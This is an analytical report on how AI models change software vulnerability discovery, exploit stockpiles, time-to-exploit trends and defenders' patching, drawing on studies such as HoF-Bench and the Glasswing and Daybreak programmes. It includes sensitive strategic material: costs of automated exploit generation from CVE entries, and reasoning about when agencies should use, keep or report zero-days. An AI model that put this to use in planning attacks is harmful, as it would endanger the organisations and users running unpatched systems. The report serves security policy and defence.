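In 2026 researchers began to publish data on how often different AI models find the same flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 model configurations twice each and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best configuration used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and found 160 of them, or 60 per cent. Only 38 flaws were found by just one model, and the other 86 per cent were each found by at least two.

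A single run still misses many flaws. Depending on the model, an average run found 68 to 91 per cent of the flaws that two runs of the same model found together. Applying the fish-counting method to these overlaps suggests that two runs found about 77 to 99 per cent of the flaws each model could find. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so the real shares are probably lower. But the results suggest that each model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program, and that repeated scans can find a large share of them.

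Weaker models can find many of the flaws that AI has already found. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models from below the frontier on 95 publicly known flaws that AI systems had discovered. With four passes each, the models together found 84, while the best model alone found 65. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. A state could not safely assume that a flaw is secret just because an expensive model found it first. The result may overstate the models' ability, since they could have learned about some of these flaws in training.

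A smaller test from the spring found less overlap. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models had three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Other models may therefore be fairly unlikely to rediscover the strongest model's finds at first. *HoF-Bench* suggests that rediscovery becomes more likely as cheaper models improve, although the two tests used different flaws.

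If an agency's stock consisted of flaws that current models can find, one thorough search by defenders could remove as much of it as several years of ordinary rediscovery. A defender who found and fixed 60 per cent of the stock, the share that GLM-5.3 found in the October study, would leave 40 per cent. Ordinary rediscovery at 20 per cent a year would take about four years to reduce the stock that far. Defenders would not need a restricted American model for such a search.

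Flaws that an agency's own experts found years ago may be much safer from rediscovery. Nobody else had found some of the exploits RAND studied for more than nine years, whereas AI had already shown it could find every flaw in *HoF-Bench*. Only the agencies can test how much of their older stock AI would expose.

### Whether the supply will run out

*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes two outcomes of mass discovery that it considers reasonable. AI searches might become so thorough that defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left. Companies would also scan new code before release, so it would reach users largely free of vulnerabilities. Alternatively, each generation of models might find subtler flaws that the previous one had missed.

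Firefox offers some evidence both that flaws are plentiful and that a software maker can fix them quickly. Mythos Preview found many flaws there that Opus 4.6 had missed. But according to *Cyber Superstorms*, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, more than in the previous 14 months combined. A supply of flaws that seems large to one model can still shrink fast if the maker has enough staff to fix what the next model finds.

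New code adds to the supply of flaws. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines before thorough review, though most bugs are not vulnerabilities. For OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security, they cite a study that found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. If AI lets a company write twice as much code of the same quality, the company creates twice as many flaws and must catch half of those it would otherwise release to keep the number released from rising. It is unclear whether AI-written code has more flaws per line than human code.

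Some flaws will stay open no matter how often people find them. Thirteen of the exploits RAND studied were for products whose makers no longer issued fixes. Rediscovery lets more people use such an exploit but does not end its value.

### Use, keep or report

If software flaws are sparse, mass discovery may erode a state's stock of exploits as well as build it. The state with the best model could quickly collect exploits for most of the software its rivals use. But once defenders had a similar model, they would find and fix many of the same flaws, and the stock would shrink within months. The leading state could instead report the flaws it finds. This would protect its own networks and ruin exploits that rivals hold, even if it did not know which ones they were, but it would also give up much of its own access to rivals' systems.

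If flaws are dense, the leader is better able to attack because it can keep its stock and easily replace any losses. But its rivals can find plenty of flaws too, and the leader cannot protect itself by fixing the ones it knows about. This makes exclusivity, one of the five conditions for a decisive advantage, harder to achieve.

The leader gains most if its models find flaws that other models miss, or if it finds flaws faster than makers fix them. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in important software and makers fix 300, the backlog of open flaws grows by 700 a month, and rediscovery does little to limit the leader's choice of targets. Such a backlog is realistic, since by November 2026 maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Any rival whose models could find the same flaws could also exploit them.

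A rival's open-weight models give the leader another advantage. An American agency could run GLM-5.3 repeatedly on the software its exploits target, report the flaws the model finds and keep secret the ones it misses. A Chinese agency could not easily do the same with an American model that only selected partners can use. The American agency would still have to guess what any stronger, unreleased Chinese models could find.

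Faster rediscovery also makes it riskier to save an exploit for a crisis. If c is the yearly rediscovery rate, waiting a year makes sense only if the exploit would then be worth more than 1/(1 − c) times its value today. Its value would have to rise by 6 per cent at a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, by 25 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent, and double at a rate of 50 per cent. An agency that expects AI to expose its stock therefore has a reason to use its exploits soon.

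*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post, gives reasons why agencies might still wait to use their exploits. AI may not find their most valuable exploits, and an exploit may be worth far more in a crisis than in routine spying. Agencies that expect powerful AI tools soon may also worry less about losing their current stock. But this could equally make them more willing to use it, since they expect to replace it. Using an exploit may also not reveal the flaw. None of the researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, although they seldom learned how customers used them.

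## The time from disclosure to exploitation

A fix protects only the machines that install it. Attackers can break into the rest through a publicly known flaw, without a secret stock of exploits. Time-to-exploit is the interval from a vulnerability's disclosure or fix to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. In the best-known figures, from Mandiant, the average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to below zero in 2024. Most of that fall happened before AI models could hack well, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

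### One flaw, several answers

Suppose hackers first use a flaw on 1 March. The software's maker announces it on 10 March and releases a fix on 15 March, and the CVE catalogue publishes an entry on 20 March. On 25 March the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds the flaw to its public list of exploited flaws. The time-to-exploit is −9 days measured from the announcement, −14 from the fix and −19 from the catalogue entry. An analyst who treats the CISA listing date as the date of first use gets +5 days from the catalogue entry.

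Studies measure the time to exploitation from different starting points. Mandiant counts from the release of the fix. *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, counts from the publication of the CVE entry because defenders often first hear of a flaw then. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity acknowledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that reality is more complex.

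The type of average can matter even more than the dates. Suppose five flaws have times of −20, −5, 2, 10 and 328 days. The median is 2 days and the mean is 63, but without the last flaw the mean is about −3. Real data are similarly skewed. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from publication to CISA listing. From 2024 to 2025, the median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5.

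The mean can be negative even when attackers usually strike after the fix. If attackers use nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 100 days before it, the mean is about −7 days. Such a mean combines two different activities, finding a zero-day and exploiting a flaw that the maker has already fixed. It also counts only the first attack on each flaw. In 2025, for example, at least two hacking groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix and three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

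### Mandiant's series

Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reports Mandiant's averages up to 2022, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* adds the 2023 figure. The latest value, an estimate for 2025, comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The share of zero-days for 2018–19 comes from *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's analysis of 60 flaws.

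| Period | Average time-to-exploit | Share first attacked before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

Changes in method may account for part of the fall. Metrick and colleagues included old flaws that attackers first used in 2019, including one catalogued in 2010. One nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the mean of 60 flaws. Their article does not give the 63-day average, so it is unclear whether Mandiant included such cases in that figure. The later samples contain only flaws disclosed in the years under study, which rules out delays that long.

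Seven of the 246 flaws from 2021–22 still had no fix, so the gap between first attack and fix was still growing for them. Mandiant stopped counting that gap at the end of the year, and Duo reports that the average would otherwise have been 20 days instead of 32. For 2023, Mandiant's report *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) left out 15 outliers, and the average with them was 47 days. If Mandiant had made the opposite choice both times, its average would have risen from 20 days to 47.

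The growing share of zero-days also lowers the average. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the fix. The other flaws must then have been exploited an average of about 117 days after it to produce the 2021–22 overall average of 32 days. If attackers got no faster at exploiting either kind of flaw, the 2023 share of zero-days would still lower the overall average to 21 days, which accounts for 11 days of the actual 27-day fall.

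Attackers probably also sped up. Duo reports that 23 of the flaws from 2021–22, about a quarter of those that were not zero-days, were first attacked more than six months after disclosure. For 2023, attackers used nearly all the flaws that were not zero-days within six months of the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Mandiant had less time to observe late attacks on the 2023 flaws, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

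### What other records show

VulnCheck's data show a smaller change. In 2024, attackers used 23.6 per cent of exploited flaws on or before the day of the CVE entry. The share was 29 per cent in 2025 and 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also reports that the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Much of that fall in the median reflects fewer newly recorded attacks on old flaws. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the share of flaws first attacked more than a year after the CVE entry fell from 36 per cent of the 2025 flaws to 30 per cent of the 2026 ones. The share attacked within 31 days of the entry barely changed, from 38 to 39 per cent, so a rush of early attacks does not explain the shorter median.

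The number of early attacks has also barely changed. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with Garrity's half-year figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of CVE entries grew by 45 per cent over the previous six months. AI may have helped researchers publish many more flaws, but by June attackers were not exploiting many more.

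Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44* reports a much steeper decline, using data from the security firm Flashpoint. Flashpoint's average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 296 in 2023 and 44 in 2025. Its 2023 figure is nearly sixty times Mandiant's figure of 5 days for the same year. If Flashpoint sorts flaws by year of disclosure, part of the decline is automatic, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 cannot yet have taken 745 days to be exploited.

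CISA's list is useful for setting priorities but far from complete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

The US telecoms company Verizon studies breaches instead of individual flaws. In its 2026 report, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, exploitation overtook stolen credentials as the most common way attackers got in, for the first time in the report's 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). It accounted for 31 per cent of breaches (Tenable, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*). Mandiant's share for 2025 is almost the same, at 32 per cent, but exploits have led its ranking for six years. The change in Verizon's ranking is therefore weak evidence that attackers suddenly changed their methods.

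Verizon's data on defenders may be more important. SecurityWeek reports that the median time to fully install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organisations patched 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38 per cent. The typical organisation also had 50 per cent more listed flaws to patch. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to this growing difficulty with patching than to AI.

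### How many systems are still exposed

The delay before an attack matters because defenders use that time to install the fix. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the systems that are still vulnerable install it. The share still exposed t days after the fix is then

E(t) = 0.5^(t/30)

About 48 per cent are still exposed on day 32, compared with 89 per cent on day 5 and 100 per cent if the attack comes before the fix. The table also shows patching speeds based on Verizon's 43 days and on the three-day deadline that CISA now recommends for some of the most dangerous flaws.

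| First attack | Half patch every 3 days | Half patch every 30 days | Half patch every 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | almost none | 23% | 36% |
| Day 32 | 0.1% | 48% | 60% |
| Day 5 | 31% | 89% | 92% |
| Day 1 | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Before the fix | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Attacking sooner after disclosure gains little against defenders who patch slowly. If defenders patch half of their remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, moving an attack from day 5 to day 1 adds only 9 percentage points to the share of systems still exposed. If they patch half every three days, the same change raises that share from 31 to 79 per cent. A state that can build exploits within hours therefore gains most against well-run networks that patch quickly, which are often the ones it most wants to enter.

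The calculation is only a rough guide, because the same average delay can produce very different levels of exposure. If attackers use half of all flaws on the day of the fix and the other half on day 64, the average delay is 32 days, but the average exposure is 61 per cent instead of 48. The formula also overestimates how quickly the slowest defenders install fixes. It predicts that almost everyone will have installed a fix after a year, but the organisations Verizon studied left about three-quarters of the listed flaws unpatched.

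Installing a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies install on network devices, where it has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days and often survives attempts to remove it. A state that wants lasting access only needs to get in during the days or weeks before its target installs the fix.

### From a published fix to an exploit

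An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn where the flaw was. In the earlier picture program example, the new version might check that the stated width matches the file, so the attacker would know to try a false width on the old one. With open-source software, anyone can read the change, which may come with a test file that triggers the flaw. With closed software, the attacker usually has to compare machine code, which takes more skill.

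Attackers often exploited flaws quickly even before they had AI. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018–19 that attackers appear to have used within two days of someone publishing exploit code or a demonstration. But speed depends heavily on the flaw, as two 2023 examples from Help Net Security show. Attackers soon exploited a simple login flaw in a WordPress payments plugin because they could automate the attack. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, although exploits were public, because they had to get past several protections. AI has more room to speed up attacks like the Fortinet one.

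Laboratory experiments show that AI has made it cheap to exploit known flaws. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of 15 such flaws, and it exploited 87 per cent of them at an estimated $8.80 per success. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7 per cent, so most of its success depended on them.

In 2025, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet built a system that reads a software flaw's description and fix, writes an exploit, and tests it on both the flawed and the repaired version. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, they report working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar each. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which a system rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a verified exploit for 428 of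 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

At that price, trying to exploit every flaw published in the first half of 2026 (roughly 35,000 CVE entries, based on Garrity's figures) would cost about $100,000. Any state and many criminal groups could afford this. The true cost would be higher, because the experiments used software that researchers could easily obtain and run. An exploit that works on a test machine may also fail on a target with extra protections.

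The leading models have had a brief advantage in exploiting difficult flaws. In browser exploits, for example, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by about four months. That lead is long enough to matter for any one fix, since many organisations take more than a month to install it. But a leader would have to turn each new fix into intrusions at once, and it could enter fewer machines each day as organisations installed the fix.

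### How much of the fall AI explains

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had occurred by 2023. AI agents were still very weak at hacking then, and AISI put their 50 per cent time horizon at under ten minutes early that year. Rapid7 (2023) found a median time-to-exploit of one day among 50 notable flaws from 2022, though a selection of notable flaws tends to include those that attackers exploited quickly.

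If AI caused the entire fall after 2023, it would account for 12 of the 70 days, or about a sixth. Its real share up to 2025 is probably much closer to zero. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consultancy, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck (2026) found that the number of same-year flaws with exploit code rose by 16.5 per cent in 2025, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Google has identified one attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, and it may have prevented the attack.

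A rise in zero-days explains more of the early fall. Google Cloud counted 81 zero-days used in attacks in 2021 and 55 in 2022, and even the lower number was almost double that of 2020. Chinese state groups used more of them than those of any other country. Google Cloud's count was then 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so it has not risen steadily since 2021. TechInformed reports that in 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

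Espionage groups have also turned to network appliances such as routers and remote-access gateways, which face the internet and often cannot run ordinary security software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that espionage groups rose from 8 per cent of the hacking groups Mandiant observed in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025. Investigators who find an espionage intrusion may trace the first use of the flaw back many months. In a sample of 138 flaws, the size of Mandiant's for 2023, three zero-days that had been in use for a year before the fix would lower the mean time to exploitation by eight days, more than the change from 2024 to 2025.

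Better detection could therefore make the average fall even if attackers' behavior did not change. It also affects VulnCheck's data, where Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to security firms starting to assign many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins. Mass scanning, in which attackers automatically search the internet for vulnerable machines, probably also contributes to the exploitation of these plugins. Website software made up a third of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and a simple flaw in a popular plugin gives attackers thousands of targets.

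Existing averages cannot separate these causes, but more detailed data could.

| Main cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| AI builds exploits faster | Attacks on fixed flaws come sooner, especially where the exploit used to take experts weeks |
| Attackers use more zero-days | More attacks come before the fix, with no change in the delay after it |
| Mass scanning | Simple flaws in common products come under attack sooner, while hard ones do not |
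| Spies target network appliances | The fall is much larger for appliances than for other products |
| Better detection | Investigators find earlier first attacks for past years too, while a fixed set of decoy machines records no change |

Analysts would need to publish each flaw's product, the difficulty of the exploit, and the dates of the fix and first attack. They would also need to follow each year's flaws for the same length of time. The most useful period to examine is the months after late August 2026, when GLM-5.3's weights became public, but VulnCheck's figures stop in June. AI companies could check their usage records to see whether anyone had used their models to build exploits that later appeared in attacks, but developers of open-weight models have no usage records for copies that people run themselves.

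## Whether defenders gain as quickly as attackers

Models that can build an exploit from a published fix can also find the flaw first and help repair it. The fourth condition for a decisive advantage, that defence stays slow enough for an attacker to exploit, therefore depends on which side puts the models to use faster.

### Costs, organisation and a finite set of flaws

Strategists use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, but they have no agreed way to measure it. Some writers measure it by the damage an attack can do, and others by how difficult or efficient each side's operations are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* therefore treats how AI shifts the balance as a more useful question than which side has the advantage now.

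Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that the balance depends on what each side has to spend to build and manage a capable organisation, so it differs from one pair of opponents to another. Her account, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, disputes the common view that cyberspace favours attack because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to guard them all. A bank that knows what software runs on each of its machines can install a fix cheaply, while a bank without such a list may take weeks to find the machines that need it. Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, which she estimated had cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. On her view, AI helps whichever side's costs it cuts more, and that side may differ between a software company and a hospital.

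Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when both sides invest more, the attacker tends to benefit at first and the defender later. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, attribute this to two features of software. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has not found and fixed, and a program that nobody changes contains a finite number of flaws.

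Suppose an attacker and a defender each independently have the same chance p of finding any given flaw in a program. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 83% |
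| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When both sides find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement removes more usable flaws through the defender's search than it adds through the attacker's. But the defender still has to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one.

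The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. The calculation also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only a share f of them, the attacker can use 10p(1 − fp) flaws on average. With f at 12 per cent, that is 4.7 flaws when p is 50 per cent and 8.0 when p is 90 per cent. Better search on both sides starts to lower this number only if the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds.

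Murphy and Stone add that new features, new staff and even security fixes can introduce flaws, so a defender who has found every existing flaw still has to look for new ones.

### The head start from Glasswing and Daybreak

A developer can give defenders time to search for flaws before attackers do by withholding a strong model from the public. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among them. Most of these make software that other organisations depend on, so one repair can protect many customers.

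On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered power, water, health care and communications, and a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Free Press Journal names India, Japan and Germany among the countries.

The partners' reports suggest that they found flaws much faster than before and repaired many of them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. The partners have not published how many flaws they have repaired in total, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the ten thousand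 serious ones have been fixed.

OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, with Cisco, Oracle, CrowdStrike and others as launch partners, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It admitted more people than Glasswing did. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, defenders who proved their identity and purpose got fuller access, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's reason, quoted by CyberScoop, was that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". By 22 June OpenAI had access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and security companies could build GPT-5.5 into their products.

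OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also reports that Codex Security, the company's tool for checking code, scanned more than 30,000 codebases from March to June. People marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic check classified over 500,000 as fixed. These figures are not comparable with counts of flaws that outside experts have confirmed, because a finding may be a trivial weakness or a mistake by the tool.

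The head start was short, because the weights of GLM-5.3 became public around the end of August. The first Glasswing partners had nearly five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at exploiting vulnerabilities. The June group had about three months, and users of the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which came out on 22 June, had about two. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

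Three months is also roughly how long the software industry allows for fixing a single flaw. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days after reporting it before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If a partner admitted on 2 June had found and reported a flaw in someone else's code that day, the 90 days would have ended on 31 August.

Governments can also cut short defenders' head start. On 12 June, ten days after the Glasswing expansion, the US Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners on 26 June. For the two weeks in between, defenders were without tools that some had already built into their work.

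### From a report to a repaired machine

A flaw passes through four steps before a fix protects anyone, and AI does not speed them equally.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reproducing the flaw, spotting duplicates, drafting the report | Experts have to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is |
| Fix | Drafting the patch and its tests | Maintainers have to check that the patch removes the cause and breaks nothing else |
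| Release | Testing the new version | Makers of other products that contain the code have to update them as well |
| Installation | Listing the affected machines and planning the update | Operators have to find time to stop the machines, and some old equipment gets no updates |

Triage was already a bottleneck in May. Anthropic and the six security firms it employs had confirmed 827 serious flaws that they had not yet reported. Maintainers were overwhelmed by poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits complained that other AI reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about what the software is supposed to protect against (the project's security model). For example, a report may describe an attack that only an administrator could carry out, even though an administrator already controls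 the machine.

Maintainers then need time to write the fix. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Many projects have few people to do this work. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited by OpenAI, found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

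The backlog grew as a result. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic's count of flaws reported to open-source projects rose by about 650 a month, while its count of fixed ones rose by about 100. The share fixed doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still open rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them even if no more were reported. The figures for the two dates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

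OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to get round the shortage by sending engineers to open-source projects. The engineers, from Trail of Bits, spend a week with each project, and one of them checks every finding before the maintainers see it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. They also write patches. In the first week they worked on 19 projects, which accepted 37 patches, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By November they had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 472. The accepted patches equal 23 per cent of the issues reported, nearly twice Anthropic's share, although some of the issues may not be security flaws.

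In that count, maintainers had accepted about 70 per cent of the patches they received and still had 207 to deal with, while 1,376 issues had no patch. The delay in these projects therefore came mainly from a shortage of people who could turn a confirmed issue into a good patch. Money and better models could both reduce that shortage, but these projects had volunteered for help and may be more willing than most to accept it.

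Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Defenders still have to install a fix once it is released, and the obstacle is often management. Murphy and Stone describe how the US credit agency Equifax learned in March 2017 of a critical flaw in a tool for building web applications. Its staff updated the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers entered through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching, but the company had not acted on it, so a better AI model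 would have helped only if someone had decided to use it.

### Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

A defender also has to keep the system working during the repair. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. A team lost points if its defender's changes stopped the machine's services.

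| Result | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 (15.2%) |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers until they also had to keep the services running. The attackers' success rate was then 4.3 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance. The defenders often cut off legitimate users by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

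The sample is too small to firmly support "near parity". The results are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers. The rules also helped each side in different ways. The defenders had the administrator's password while the attackers had only a network address, but a defender who patched one flaw might have left others open. The time limit cut off long attacks but also left defenders no time to test a patch properly. Balassone and several colleagues work for or with Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. People also had to step in when the agents got stuck. The drop from 25 successful defences to 11 under the stricter standard, which a hospital or power company would apply, is a more reliable finding because it compares the same defenders under both standards.

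### Organisations that cannot absorb the new tools

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching. British government figures from 2025 suggest such organisations are common. Only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

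Neglecting security was a fairly reasonable gamble while skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm is worth £10,000 and one attempt in twenty works. Each attempt is worth £500 on average, so a criminal would not pay an expert £2,000 to make it. But the NCSC found in early 2026 that a full AI attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. If the AI succeeded as often as the expert, the attack would be profitable on average.

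Murphy and Stone expect more people to carry out attacks as attacks get cheaper, including some who could not have hacked anything before. They also expect investigators to have more trouble identifying attackers, because an AI system works at all hours and need not reuse its owner's usual tools. They argue that attackers who want to avoid provoking governments may still provoke them, because attackers are bad at predicting the damage they will cause. The group that attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, in 2021 said afterwards that it had not meant to disrupt society.

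Their prediction of a surge has been only partly tested. VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked soon after publication had barely changed by June 2026, but it excludes attacks that use stolen passwords or old flaws and ends before the release of GLM-5.3.

Trailing-edge organisations can also buy some of their defence from others. Companies that monitor customers' networks say AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite IBM's finding that breaches cost organisations with extensive security AI over $2 million less on average. Such organisations are probably better run in other ways too, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

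### The Five Eyes warning and the NCSC's case for defence

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to pose a greater risk than people had assumed. They told organisations that their assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) links the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might soon catch up with American models. The release of GLM-5.3's weights about two months later confirmed the timing, at least for access to the tools.

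The agencies addressed company boards as well as technical staff. In the passage that Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* quotes, they called cyber risk a leadership responsibility and told leaders to make sure their controls would work in a real incident. Equifax would have failed that test even though it had security staff, regular audits and a written patching policy.

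The NCSC, the British member of the group, also argues that defenders can keep an advantage. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it believes AI can be a net benefit to security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. Its plan for a "Cyber Shield" pairs AI agents that look for weaknesses with others that defend the same systems in real time. The NCSC also noted in March that AI attackers were noisy and fairly easy to detect, which supports its case for well-monitored networks. Irregular's later tests showed little improvement in stealth.

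The argument depends mostly on whether defenders adopt frontier tools. Woodward and Rogoyski consider these tools unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems, and the contests point to the same problem. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects AI to first expose organisations that have neglected the basics.

### Technology firms, ordinary firms and infrastructure

Large technology firms are probably gaining at least as fast as attackers when it comes to securing their own products. They had the models first, and they can change their own code and send out updates quickly. It is less clear that they are keeping up in defending their networks. Murphy and Stone point out that Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft in 2023, and that the US government partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture.

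How soon ordinary firms benefit depends on the software they use. They get large firms' fixes almost automatically for hosted email and up-to-date browsers, but they have to maintain their own servers and custom programs. Attackers are likely to gain first against those systems, because renting or downloading a model takes less time than reorganising a company. Security providers that build AI into their services could narrow the gap within a year or two for customers who can pay.

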